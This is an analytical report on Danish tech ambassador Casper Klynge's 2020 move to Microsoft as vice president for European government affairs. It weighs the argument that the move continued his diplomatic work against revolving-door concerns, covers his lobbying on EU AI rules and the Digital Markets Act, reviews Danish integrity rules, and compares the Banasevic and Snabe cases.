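# Casper Klynge's move from Denmark's tech ambassador post to Microsoft

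## The Danish post and the job at Microsoft

Casper Klynge, a Danish diplomat, was Denmark's first ambassador to the technology industry from 2017 to 2020. He represented the Danish government to companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft, much as other ambassadors represent it to France or Japan. On 17 January 2020, Microsoft announced that Klynge would join it as vice president for European government affairs. Government affairs covers a company's relations with governments and legislators, including lobbying, so Klynge would now represent one of the companies he had dealt with as ambassador.

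Klynge has described his move to Microsoft as largely a continuation of the same work. It also fits a pattern that critics of lobbying object to in general, in which officials go to work for the companies they used to deal with. How well each description fits depends a good deal on what the two jobs involved.

### The tech ambassador

The idea became public on 27 January 2017, when Anders Samuelsen, then Denmark's foreign minister, gave an interview to the newspaper Politiken. He argued that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft affected Denmark as much as whole countries did. The Local's *In world first, Denmark to name a digital ambassador* (2017) translates him as calling them "a type of new nations and we need to confront that". In SBS's *Denmark to appoint ambassador to Google, Apple and Microsoft*, Denmark only has "to deal with" them. The milder version probably catches the tone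 better, since Samuelsen also said in the interview that he wanted closer ties with the companies.

He relied heavily on the companies' size to make his case, pointing out that Apple and Google would only just miss a place in the G20 if they were countries. That comparison is loose, because it sets a company's market value (the price of all its shares) beside a country's output in a single year. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *What is TechPlomacy?* makes a fuller case that does not depend on this comparison. It argues that new technology was changing jobs, elections, taxation and security across borders, that the companies behind it had become as powerful as states, and that policymakers were struggling to keep up. States were also competing over technology. "TechPlomacy" was the ministry's name for the resulting policy of treating technology and technology companies as matters of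 foreign policy. *Diplomacy in the Digital Age* (Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard, 2020) calls the gap that the policy was supposed to close a "diplomatic deficit".

Denmark also had a commercial interest in the tech companies. A week before the interview, Facebook had announced a data centre in Odense, and Apple was planning another in Viborg. Danish officials had courted each company for three years. Critics suspected that the new post was a way to build on these investments and advertise Denmark to other investors, according to NPR's *Denmark's foreign service will soon send an ambassador to the tech world* (2017). Others called the post symbolic, because Samuelsen had not yet said who would fill it or with what resources. He denied that it was symbolic in *TechPlomacy*, an essay for HuffPost, and promised money and staff at headquarters and abroad. He also wrote that Denmark would agree with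 the companies on some things and disagree on others, as it does with foreign governments, and that both were good reasons to talk.

Martin Marcussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, had a more basic objection. He told NPR that asking an ambassador to deal with transnational companies implies that these companies have the same status as sovereign states, which he thought questionable in principle and in practice. Microsoft's director in Denmark, Marianne Dahl Steensen, welcomed the post but similarly questioned the title. "We represent an industry and can hardly be equated with a nation," she told Politiken.

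The ministry named Klynge tech ambassador on 26 May 2017. He was ambassador to Indonesia at the time and had previously been ambassador to Cyprus, deputy head of a NATO reconstruction team in Helmand, Afghanistan, and head of the European Union's planning mission for civilian crisis management in Kosovo, according to Nordic Edge's *Casper Klynge*. His career had been more in security and crisis work than in technology, although the ministry's press release, which NordenBladet reprinted, credited him with writing about digitisation and working on export promotion.

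Klynge took up the post on 1 September 2017. By then, according to Reuters' *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), technological diplomacy was one of the government's five foreign policy priorities. The others were national security, Brexit, the Arctic, and migration, instability and terrorism, which were grouped as one priority. Klynge told Reuters he wanted a channel of communication that would promote Danish interests and also benefit the tech companies.

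Klynge had a global mandate and worked from Silicon Valley, with a secretariat at the ministry in Copenhagen. The office later had a presence in Beijing too. *Introducing TechPlomacy*, a profile from Klynge's time, includes Beijing, but the ministry's current page, *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, lists only Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. His brief covered cyber security, disinformation, terrorism online, digital taxation, privacy and artificial intelligence, along with development policy and the promotion of exports and investment. He might therefore need to complain to a company about its handling of personal data while hoping that it would build in Jutland. Many ordinary ambassadors face the same tension with the countries they are sent to.

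Despite its broad remit, the office had few tools. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it put the concerns and questions of Danish authorities to the companies in "a direct and frank dialogue", and worked to influence the international agenda on technology through alliances, multilateral bodies and partnerships. It sent insights from both kinds of work to policymakers in Copenhagen by diplomatic cable and podcast. The tech ambassador had no regulatory power and could not fine a company, license its products or write rules that it had to obey. Rules that bind technology companies in Denmark come from the Danish parliament and, to a large extent, from the European Union, whose main institutions are in Brussels, where Klynge went next.

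### The move in January 2020

Microsoft (2020) announced that Klynge would take over its EU government affairs team in Brussels from John Frank, who would move to New York to open a Microsoft office for relations with the UN. Frank had led the Brussels team since November 2015, according to the United Nations' *John Frank*. Both changes would take effect on 1 March, 44 days after the announcement.

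In the new job, Klynge would report directly to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. He would sit on the senior leadership team of the company's Corporate, External and Legal Affairs group, alongside Frank and Fred Humphries, who ran government affairs in the United States. He would be responsible for all of Microsoft's government affairs and public policy work across Europe, with a team in Brussels and other capitals.

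Microsoft said Klynge would deepen the company's understanding of European priorities and make it "a constructive partner" to policymakers. Klynge said in the same announcement that bringing the industry and governments closer together had been among the most important work of his career. A Microsoft blog listing from October 2020 shows that Nikolaj Waedegaard, one of his co-authors on the article about the Danish post, had joined him as chief of staff for European government affairs.

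### What the vice president does in Brussels

Much of the work is meetings. In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, a June 2020 essay for Microsoft's blog, Klynge listed the people he had been talking to: European commissioners, EU officials, members of the European Parliament, government representatives, trade associations, academics and civil society groups. Nearly all of these conversations happened by video, because the pandemic closed his office two weeks after he started. *Casper Klynge*, a later OECD biography, adds NATO and commercial partners to the list.

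A short note by DG Trade (2020), the European Commission's trade department, describes one such meeting, held at Microsoft's request on 9 January 2020, before Klynge arrived. Microsoft had a large stake in future trade rules, and its representatives were speaking to the officials who would negotiate them. They supported the talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization and wanted the EU and the United States to work together on digital trade. They also said that free trade agreements should pay more attention to artificial intelligence, including access to data and ways to make different countries' rules compatible. The meeting did not produce any agreement or decision.

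LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* collects the company's entries from the Commission's published list of high-level meetings with lobbyists. On 20 January 2020, three days after the announcement, Microsoft met with four commissioners. During Klynge's first months, the subjects included disinformation, distance learning, the planned Digital Services Act (the EU's law on how online platforms must handle illegal content) and the Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence. Digital taxation came up in June 2021.

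Most entries do not identify who represented Microsoft, so they do not show how many of these meetings Klynge attended. The closest is an entry for 6 January 2021, when the head of the Commission's justice department met Microsoft's "Vice President for European Government Affairs". They discussed two subjects that matter a great deal to Microsoft because it stores other people's data. The first was electronic evidence, meaning how police obtain data that companies hold in other countries. The second was the aftermath of the Schrems ruling, in which the EU's highest court had struck down a framework for sending personal data to the United States.

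Microsoft lists posts from 2021 under Klynge's name that support new EU rules for "gatekeepers", the dominant online platforms, and call for a transatlantic technology alliance. Inside the company, the team prepares executives to meet politicians, which would be familiar work for a former ambassador. A job notice on the Public Affairs Council's site describes the work as writing briefing materials and profiles of the people executives will meet, and advising on protocol.

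Microsoft was one of the biggest corporate lobbyists in Brussels when Klynge joined. It declared about €5 million in EU lobbying spending for 2019, second among individual companies to Google, which declared at least €8 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020). Both organisations campaign against corporate influence, but the figures are the companies' own, from the EU's Transparency Register. A year later, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) put Microsoft's declared annual spending at €5.25 million and its lobbying staff at 7.5 full-time equivalents. By then Facebook had overtaken Microsoft, and Google's figure had fallen to €5.75 million.

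These sums include more than salaries. In its register entry for the year to June 2024, when its declared spending had risen to between €7 million and €8 million, Microsoft explains that it counts staff costs, white papers, blogs, conferences and sponsorships, plus fees to consultancies, law firms and trade associations for advocacy on its behalf. The register covers only work on EU policy, so it leaves out work on purely national laws in Berlin or Warsaw, which Klynge was also responsible for.

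Neither Klynge nor Frank appears in LobbyFacts' list of people who have held European Parliament access passes for Microsoft. That is consistent with a job of directing the lobbyists and attending the senior meetings, though a pass would have been of little use to Klynge in his first year because of the pandemic.

It is difficult to tell from titles and meeting lists how hard the team pushed against particular rules. Bank and colleagues argue that large technology firms had begun to embrace regulation in public while still resisting it in private. Their accusation is against the industry as a whole, and a blog post supporting gatekeeper rules cannot confirm or refute it for Microsoft.

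### After Microsoft

Klynge held the Brussels job for about two and a half years, until 2022. Microsoft introduced Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde as its new vice president for European government affairs on 26 October 2022. In *Protecting fundamental values and driving technological progress in the EU*, Linde already described several weeks of conversations, some of them at the UN General Assembly, which holds its main debate in September, so Klynge had probably handed over by then. The Org's profile *Casper Klynge*, which software seems to have compiled, lists him at Microsoft until December 2022 and in his next job from November. He may have stayed on the payroll for a few weeks after giving up the post, or the profile may be wrong.

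Klynge next joined the Danish Chamber of Commerce, a business association, as a senior vice president responsible for technology, media, telecommunications and several other sectors. He stayed for nearly two years, according to GovConExec's *Casper Klynge Joins Zscaler to Lead Government Partnerships Business*. On 12 August 2024 Zscaler (2024), an American cloud security company, announced that he would lead its government partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including public policy work. Ryan Gillis, who led Zscaler's government partnerships worldwide, said he had worked with Klynge since Klynge's time as tech ambassador. Klynge still held the Zscaler post in 2026, when he gave the interview in TechRadar's *The companies that will not respond, will not align with those requirements*.

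The revolving door is the usual name for movement between public office and the companies or interests it deals with. Some governments try to slow it with a cooling-off period, a set time after leaving office when a former official may not take certain jobs or make certain contacts, or needs approval to do so. One worry behind such rules is a conflict of interest, where a private interest, such as a hoped-for job, could affect how an official carries out public duties.

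## The case that the move continued the same work

After Klynge joined Microsoft, people kept asking him whether it had been an enormous professional change. In a June 2020 essay for Microsoft's blog, he answered that in many ways the move "represents continuity" and that the mission was almost the same, seen from a different angle. As ambassador he had helped governments understand the technology industry, and now he was helping Microsoft "understand and support European priorities".

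The reasons Klynge gave in Microsoft's January announcement were more about the company. He admired its management and credited it with "standing up to defend core democratic values". He also expected Europe to keep setting limits for technology, and wanted to contribute to that from inside Microsoft. Brad Smith said technology companies needed to work with governments "in a supportive and collaborative way", and that Klynge and John Frank would help Microsoft do so. Companies rarely mention drawbacks when announcing a senior hire, so these statements are weak evidence of how the job would work in practice.

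### The argument in steps

Klynge gave a fuller defence in early 2022, on an online panel at Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank in London. Microsoft had supported the research project behind the event. When an audience member asked whether lobbying would stop the US Congress from protecting people's data, Klynge replied that lobbying was "not necessarily only a bad thing". He said his team followed EU politics for Microsoft but also explained Europe to headquarters near Seattle, which he called having "Ambassadors in both directions". Occasionally that meant telling engineers to build something differently because of a European concern.

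Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and technology companies need to understand each other. Otherwise governments write rules for products they don't understand, and companies build products that Europeans object to.
2. Few people know both sides well.
3. Someone who has explained companies to a government can use the same knowledge to explain governments to a company.
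4. Both sides therefore gain when that person changes employer.

Klynge and Smith do not state the second step, but the argument depends on it, because otherwise Microsoft could have hired almost anyone. It is plausible in Klynge's case, since nobody had held a post like his before. Microsoft also already had a large lobbying operation in Brussels and was going to replace Frank with somebody. European governments might reasonably prefer that person to be someone who had spent over two years taking a government's complaints to Silicon Valley.

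The tech ambassador post also supports the argument, because it was never a regulatory role and Samuelsen had wanted closer ties with the companies from the start.

However, Klynge's description of the new job leaves out persuasion. Microsoft's blog lists 16 posts under his name from May 2020 to December 2021. Some are about biodiversity, digital skills or cybercrime, where there is little apparent conflict between Microsoft and Europe. His posts about laws and policies that the EU was still working out are the better test. These posts give the company's positions, and colleagues co-signed several of them, so they can't show what he argued for inside Microsoft.

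### Rules for artificial intelligence

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed a legal framework for high-risk uses of AI. Klynge (2020), in *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, supported the idea and summarised Microsoft's response. He wrote that developers should be open about the limits and risks of their systems, and that the law should require this if they did not do it voluntarily, at least for high-risk uses. He also asked the Commission to rely on existing law as far as possible, to ensure that compliance costs did not keep beneficial products off the market, and to assign each duty to whoever could best meet it, whether the system's developer or the organisation deploying it.

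Microsoft and the EU both wanted people to trust AI. Customers who distrust it are less likely to buy it, and clear rules make it easier to sell the same product across Europe. They could differ over who should bear the legal duties. Microsoft develops AI that other organisations deploy, so each duty the law places on deployers falls on Microsoft's customers rather than on Microsoft. The EU might also accept losing some useful products to keep harmful ones out.

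At an AI conference a year later, Klynge called it a misconception that companies like Microsoft opposed regulation, according to Microsoft's *Casper Klynge shares his thoughts on tech regulation in Europe*. He supported regulating high-risk uses but said the EU had to avoid stifling innovation. This is consistent with his earlier requests, since a company can sincerely want a law and also want it to cost less.

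"European priorities" were not fixed either. The EU went on to pass the AI Act, but by May 2025 Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, was warning that a shift towards deregulation risked eroding democratic oversight. A company that promises to support Europe's priorities therefore still has to choose between competing European views.

### Digital sovereignty and GAIA-X

Digital sovereignty is, broadly, the idea that Europe should control its own data and digital infrastructure. In his June essay, Klynge borrowed a narrower version from Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, who had said it was about Europe having the final say over the rules, not necessarily about doing everything in Europe. This version suits an American cloud company, which can follow European rules and keep its European customers. In *It's time to make tech fit for Europe*,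 Klynge (2020) accepted that Europe had a legitimate interest in controlling its data, and in the same passage praised its commitment to "competitive and open markets".

GAIA-X was a European project to build a federated cloud, in which separate providers would follow common principles. Europe was using it to push for more independence from the American and Chinese cloud giants, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *What is GAIA-X and What Do I Need To Know?* (2020). Microsoft, one of those giants, joined the project. Klynge presented the company's position at the first GAIA-X summit in November 2020, and Microsoft (2020) praised the project's "bold and thoughtful framework of principles". Joining may have been a real concession to European concerns, but it also gave Microsoft a place in a project that might otherwise have developed without it.

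By 2022 Klynge was more openly worried about the sovereignty debate. He told the Chatham House panel that it could hold back cloud use, in which Europe already trailed North America and Asia. He said small firms would miss out on cheap technology, and that data was less safe from sophisticated attacks on a server in the basement than in the cloud. He may well be right about security, but his argument also supports buying Microsoft's products.

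Klynge's best example of translation was the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's offer to let customers both store and process their data in Europe. He said Microsoft was already meeting all its legal obligations, and attributed the demand partly to psychology. Even so, the company had changed a product in response to a European worry. He did not say whether his team had brought about the change.

It also addressed only some of the concerns. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University who was on the same panel, said that Europeans worried both about what American companies did with their data and about the US government obtaining it. Keeping data in Europe does not by itself exempt an American company from American law.

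European cloud companies had a further complaint because they competed with Microsoft for customers. Microsoft (2022) announced new support for them in May 2022 and acknowledged that smaller providers' combined market share was falling. If digital sovereignty includes having strong European providers, they would probably have to grow partly by taking business from Microsoft.

### A transatlantic technology alliance

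In *Stronger Together* (June 2021), Humphries and Klynge argued for a technology alliance between Europe and the United States, built on democratic values and open markets. They wanted the two to coordinate their rules, though not necessarily to make them identical, and to agree on principles for digital trade and supply chains. They also wanted a lasting solution for transatlantic data transfers after the Schrems ruling, and proposed a formal way for industry and civil society to advise the new EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

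Data transfers are a good example of a shared interest. Klynge pointed out at Chatham House that a German carmaker needs them too, for maintenance and for developing self-driving cars. Bradford agreed that both governments had compelling reasons to want a solution. But she added that European courts decide whether an agreement protects people's fundamental rights and do not negotiate. She doubted that the United States would limit its surveillance enough to satisfy them. Microsoft would benefit from almost any agreement that survived in court, while European citizens have more reason to care about how much protection it gives them.

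Microsoft had been asking the Commission for closer EU-US work on digital trade before Klynge arrived, so on this subject, at least, he was continuing Microsoft's work as much as his own.

### The gatekeeper rules

The gatekeeper rules became the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Klynge began writing about the rules with Rima Alaily, one of Microsoft's senior lawyers, before the Commission published its proposal. In *How Europe can take the lead in setting new rules* (2020), Klynge and Alaily supported new rules and a dedicated EU regulator. They suggested counting a platform as a gatekeeper only if it both had market power that was hard to challenge and controlled access to a unique set of users. They also wanted strong rights of defence and judicial review.

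Klynge and Alaily's May 2021 post for Microsoft's blog shows the clearest overlap between European aims and Microsoft's own. The draft law would make gatekeepers in search share data about what people searched for and clicked on, and the post named Microsoft's Bing among the rivals to Google that would benefit. Klynge and Alaily also asked for restrictions on how these gatekeepers use their advertising tools and lock up default settings, particularly on phones. More competition in search was a reasonable public aim, and Microsoft stood to gain from it.

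They accepted that the law would probably cover Windows. This may have been a fairly easy concession, since they also said that competition cases and voluntary commitments had effectively regulated Windows for almost 20 years.

Elsewhere they tried to narrow the law. They argued that it should not cover cloud computing, because businesses use the cloud to run their own operations and it does not stand between them and their customers. They also argued that the Commission should be able to exempt services that were large enough to qualify but were not important gateways. Their example was that 45 million monthly users might be a lot for an operating system but insignificant for a search engine, reasoning by which the law would cover Windows but might not cover Bing.

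In December 2021, five days before the European Parliament voted on its position, *Let's stay focused and make the Digital Markets Act effective* (Alaily and Klynge, 2021) opposed extending the law beyond gatekeepers or shortening its deadlines. Alaily and Klynge asked for a structured dialogue in which the Commission would tailor the obligations to each company. As they argued, early guidance can prevent years of litigation, but it also gives a company more chances to influence its obligations. *EU's gatekeeper law needs bigger enforcement team to be effective* (Gil and Boyce, 2022) reports that Smith wanted the Commission to have more staff for this work.

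The Commission named Microsoft a gatekeeper in September 2023, for Windows and LinkedIn. In February 2024 it decided to leave out Bing, the Edge browser and Microsoft's advertising service. These decisions were close to what Klynge and Alaily had expected for Windows and argued for on search engines, although this does not show that their lobbying caused them.

On cloud services, the Commission's preliminary view was close to the opposite of what Klynge and Alaily had argued. In June 2026 it said that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and Amazon's should both be gatekeepers, even though neither met the law's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission considered both services important gateways between businesses and their customers, as TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* reported.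 In October the decision was in draft, and the Commission planned to adopt it in November, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026).

Klynge and Alaily may still have had a reasonable case in 2021. The Commission's 2026 reasoning relied partly on AI tools, which had become decisive in how businesses chose a cloud provider, and the market had changed a lot in those five years.

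### Whom the official serves

In an August 2020 opinion piece for Euronews, Haupter and Klynge (2020) wrote that Microsoft and Europe shared an ambition to make technology fit for Europe. That was a fair description of much of Klynge's work. But when Microsoft and Europe wanted different things, what he should do depended on his employer. He had answered to the Danish government as ambassador, and now he answered to Smith. In 2021 he asked EU legislators to keep the public cloud out of the DMA. If he had still been ambassador and Denmark had wanted the cloud included, his job would have been to argue for that, possibly to Microsoft.

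## The case that it was a revolving door

Klynge's move was a revolving-door case in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't establish whether the public lost anything. No named critic of the move from early 2020 is known, whether in politics, the press or transparency groups.

The general objection to such moves is that they can do harm in three ways. An official who hopes for a job may treat a possible employer leniently. The employer may then gain knowledge and contacts that the official acquired in public service. Later officials and the companies they deal with may also come to expect the same arrangement.

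### Hope of a job

Microsoft and Klynge presumably agreed on the job while he was still ambassador. There seems to be no public account of when they began talking, whether he told the foreign ministry at that point, or whether he stopped dealing with Microsoft in the meantime. He praised Brad Smith in 2018, but diplomats often praise people they need to work with.

One reply is that Klynge had little to offer Microsoft as ambassador, since he had no regulatory power and did not buy software for the Danish state. His hiring is also weak evidence of earlier favours, because Microsoft had good reason to want someone who knew European governments.

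Klynge's lack of regulatory power is a good answer to any suspicion that he traded a decision for a job, but he could still have favored Microsoft in subtler ways. He could decide how hard to press a complaint, and his office's cables helped policymakers in Copenhagen form a view of each company. An ambassador who wanted to work at Microsoft could have described it as the reasonable one among the tech giants, and his readers would have had trouble noticing the bias. Nothing suggests that Klynge did this.

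He also had reasons to be agreeable that had nothing to do with a job. "These companies are not used to having an ambassador knocking on their door," he told the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper in Silicon Valley. The paper reported that he often met with standoffish scepticism, even though he was careful not to come across as a regulator. An ambassador who depends on companies agreeing to see him will probably be polite to all of them, so even a full record of his meetings might not show whether hope of a job had made him softer.

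### Knowledge and contacts

As ambassador, Klynge would probably have known which issues Danish officials cared about most and where they might compromise. He may also have known how Microsoft's competitors had responded to the same concerns, which would be commercially useful.

Klynge's contacts were valuable too, but many of them probably came from his earlier postings, including one in Brussels working for the EU's foreign policy chief. Microsoft could have hired him for his experience in those postings alone, and it already had its own access to EU officials.

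Microsoft announced the move openly, so anyone who met Klynge afterwards could know whom he represented and discount what he said. That openness protects against disguised lobbying, but it does nothing about what he already knew. Some of that knowledge would have lost its value fairly quickly. A government's negotiating position on digital tax in 2019, for example, would be much less useful to a company two years later. Cooling-off periods work partly by letting such knowledge go out of date.

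Klynge's own defence of the move awkwardly overlaps with this concern, because he could hardly help Microsoft understand Europe without drawing on what he had learned as a diplomat. Telling the company in general terms what worries European governments seems harmless and may even help those governments, unlike disclosing their confidential positions. Most of what an experienced diplomat knows probably lies between the two, and he may not always remember which parts he learned in confidence.

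### The example for others

Klynge was the first person to hold the post, so his move set the first example of what a tech ambassador does next. His contacts from the post also seem to have stayed useful when he later joined Zscaler. A successor might notice that the job can lead to senior positions in the industry.

Even if Klynge behaved perfectly as ambassador, his move could have led later ambassadors to hope for similar jobs, so pointing out that a hire is no evidence of earlier favours does little to answer this concern. But one move isn't enough evidence that anyone's expectations changed, and the effect would be small if his successors wanted to stay in diplomacy.

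People had moved between Danish politics and technology companies before Klynge did. *Big Tech Soft Power Danmark* (Oehlenschlager and Tranberg, 2023), a report for the non-profit DataEthics.eu, describes one man who advised the politician Søren Pind when Pind was minister for development and integration, and later handled public affairs for Google for three years. He then returned to advise Pind, who had become justice minister and would later be minister for education and research. Since 2018 he has directed public policy for the Nordic countries at Meta.

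Oehlenschlager and Tranberg write that many others in Denmark pass through these "sliding doors" between lobbying and political advice, but they don't count them. They describe their work as a journalistic analysis based on desk research and interviews, and warn that it is in no way a systematic survey. It is good evidence that such moves happen in Denmark but can't show how common they are. A political adviser who owes his job to one minister is also in a different position from a career diplomat.

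Their interviews suggest that friendly relations with company staff may do more than the hope of a job to make people less critical. Rikke Frank Jørgensen, a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, said the companies' people were kind and good at their jobs, which made it hard to keep a critical distance. She pays for her own travel and accommodation when she attends their events. Tobias Bornakke, who chaired a Nordic expert group on technology and democracy, described a wish to be liked. TikTok, Apple and Microsoft had contacted him while he was chairman. A cooling-off period would do little about this, because it takes effect only after an official has left.

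### What the Danish rules required

Denmark had few rules on moves from government to private jobs in 2020. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, published its *Evaluation Report Denmark* (2019) four months before Microsoft's announcement. It found that Denmark relied heavily on trust to prevent corruption, especially among people in top government positions, and recommended rules on the jobs they could take after leaving. The European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Denmark* (2020) similarly noted that few of Denmark's integrity rules were formal.

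However, GRECO examined only ministers, their special advisers and the police, not diplomats. It is unclear whether the foreign ministry required departing ambassadors to wait or ask for approval before taking a new job. Klynge started at Microsoft within weeks of the announcement, so any waiting period was probably either short or waived.

The Danish authorities told GRECO that they didn't need special rules on the revolving door because the criminal law already covered bribery and breaches of confidentiality. Prosecutors could use those laws if Microsoft had promised a job in return for a favour, or if a former official had handed over secret documents. It is much harder to prosecute an official who does a company a favour in the unspoken hope of a job, or a former official whose advice draws on confidential knowledge without repeating it.

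The argument for leaving things alone is that Denmark has very little corruption. GRECO cited a 2017 survey in which 22% of Danes thought corruption was widespread in their country, compared with 68% across the EU. But some of the people GRECO interviewed said Danes tended to understand corruption narrowly, as bribery. If so, we can learn little from the survey about how Danes view legal moves such as Klynge's.

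GRECO was still asking for new rules six years later. It had suggested a cooling-off period, limits on certain kinds of work, or a body that former ministers would have to consult. The *Addendum to the Second Compliance Report Denmark* (2025) concluded that the authorities had not considered any of these. The authorities pointed out that special advisers who lose their jobs when an election is called or a new minister arrives get six months' notice. They stop work at once, stay on the payroll and must tell the ministry about any other job they take in that time. GRECO did not accept this duty to inform as a substitute.

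The European Commission has made the same complaint about ministers. According to DK Havenergi, an energy trade site, the Commission reported in 2024 that Danish ministers had moved to the private sector almost seven times a year over the previous 15 years. The authorities replied that the system worked well but confirmed they had no specific mechanism for monitoring it. In early 2020 a Danish minister could probably have gone to Microsoft as freely as Klynge did. Liberties (2026), a European civil liberties network, still listed the lack of binding revolving-door rules among Denmark's weaknesses.

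### Nicholas Banasevic

EU institutions do have such rules, as the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns* explains. Staff who want to take a job within two years of leaving must tell their institution. If the job relates to their last three years of work, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions, but any restriction must be proportionate because people have a right to work. Former staff must also behave with integrity and discretion indefinitely. Commission staff who handled legal cases may never work on those cases, or directly related ones, for a new employer.

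Nicholas Banasevic left the Commission's competition department in January 2022, after more than 20 years, for the law firm Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher. In July 2024 he joined Microsoft in Brussels as a vice president responsible for competition and regulation. Two campaign groups, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote to the Commission that he had been involved in its 2004 decision on Microsoft and its 2009 agreement with the company covering Windows and Office. His department could investigate companies and impose binding decisions on them, while Klynge never had comparable power over Microsoft.

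The groups suspected that Banasevic was using inside knowledge for his new employer. Their main example was that Microsoft had criticised the 2009 agreement after a global IT outage in July 2024. They thought he had probably advised on the criticism, but they inferred this from his job title and had no record of it. They asked the Commission to block the move retroactively, and then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in February 2025.

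Armangau reported in *From Brussels to Microsoft* that the Commission had approved Banasevic's move to Microsoft. According to the Ombudsman's decision, though, the Commission had approved his law firm job, with restrictions. By the time he went to Microsoft, the two years in which he had to notify the Commission had passed, but several of the restrictions still applied.

On 5 November 2025, the Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission had handled the risks. Banasevic had told his superiors about a possible conflict in July 2021, before he formally notified the Commission of the law firm job, and they took him off ongoing cases that could create one. The Commission later gave him a list of cases he could not work on. In November 2024 he asked about a case that was not on the list, and the following month the Commission told him to stay out of that one too. The Ombudsman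 was assessing the Commission's conduct, so her finding does not settle whether Banasevic ever used confidential knowledge at Microsoft.

Some of this would have suited Klynge's situation. He could have told the ministry as soon as Microsoft approached him, and a colleague could have taken over the ministry's dealings with the company. He may have done so. A case list would have been less useful, because a diplomat's work is largely conversation. A temporary ban on lobbying the Danish government might have worked better, and it would have caused Microsoft little difficulty, since Klynge had a team and all of Europe to cover.

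It also matters whether the conditions are public. In May 2024 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to publish the restrictions it had placed on another senior competition official who had joined a law firm. When restrictions are public, journalists and competitors can notice if someone breaks them, which they can't do from a job announcement alone.

### Jim Hagemann Snabe

Unlike Klynge, who left government for industry, the Danish businessman Jim Hagemann Snabe took a public role while still in business. In 2026 the Commission made him its special envoy for industrial artificial intelligence, an advisory role, while he chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

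On 10 June four campaign groups asked the Commission to withdraw the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), pointed out that Siemens had recently lobbied to take some industrial uses of AI out of the EU's AI Act. Snabe also owned more than $4 million of shares in C3.ai, an American AI software company. He sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, a particular focus of his new role. He was also on the board of Temasek, an investment company with holdings in Amazon and Nvidia.

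Under the Commission's rules, a commissioner who appoints a special adviser must ensure that the adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the role. The Commission said Snabe would suspend several positions, including those at C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) adds that there would be safeguards for his possible return to industry, though the Commission gave no details when asked about the risks. Cuomo (2026) reported that he could remain chairman of Siemens and attend fewer board meetings. If he keeps his shares in a company, suspending his board seat does not remove his financial interest in it.

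The groups had still received no reply when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

Like Klynge, Snabe had no regulatory power. His critics objected anyway, because advice on where Europe should build data centres or how it should treat industrial AI could be worth a great deal to the companies concerned. Klynge also advised a government about companies, so by the same reasoning his lack of formal power is only a partial defence. But Snabe's interests were known, and he kept some of them while in office. The only comparable interest anyone could attribute to Klynge is a prospective job at Microsoft, and only for as long as the two sides had been discussing it.

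## What the move shows about the post's dealings with companies

Denmark had asked Klynge both to build partnerships with technology companies and to hold them to account. His move to Microsoft was a fairly natural next step from building partnerships, but it also put him on the side of a company he had been asked to hold to account.

### Two aims in one mandate

According to Ewert's 2018 Roskilde University thesis, *Towards a Theory of Diplomacy in Times of Change*, the government's foreign policy strategy for 2017 and 2018 gave the tech ambassador the lead in building closer relations with the tech industry "at the highest level". The job advertisement combined classic diplomatic tasks with commercial ones. In a brief, the Danish foreign ministry said it wanted more "dialogue and collaboration" with the industry, but also alliances in which companies' size and influence were matched by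 equal responsibility.

Klynge's descriptions of the job shifted between these aims. In The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark's First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls* (2018), he called it a "broad-based dialogue" about agreements and disagreements. He said commercial work took perhaps 5 or 10 percent of his time, and that Denmark did not want to overregulate. Two months later, in the Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, he said the job was about "checks and balances" and "gradually forcing through" a sense of responsibility at company headquarters. In a 2019 interview with Rubin and Bojesen, *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*, he said it was often necessary to bang the table.

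By June 2020 Klynge was writing for Microsoft, and in one essay he described his old role as boosting "dialogue and understanding between technology giants and governments". The essay also mentions holding tech companies accountable, but as something European policymakers do. His description of the role was accurate but left out that half of the mandate, which fitted his new job less well.

Klynge had also set himself a goal that favoured partnership. In VentureBeat's *Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy* (2019), he said his team's performance indicator was getting more countries around the table, along with more companies that accepted responsibility. That is a sensible goal for a small country, but a company could largely meet it just by joining the talks and saying it accepted responsibility.

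### Getting a meeting

At first the companies seemed keen. A 2017 Computerworld headline, which Ewert cites, quotes Klynge as saying that tech companies, including some of the world's biggest, had "bombarded" his office with approaches.

In July 2018 Klynge told the Mountain View Voice that some companies had been "very, very difficult to get access to". He said his office had begun by "playing nice", and he had since spoken more sharply in public. He saw "big, big differences between the companies" but was reluctant to name the worst.

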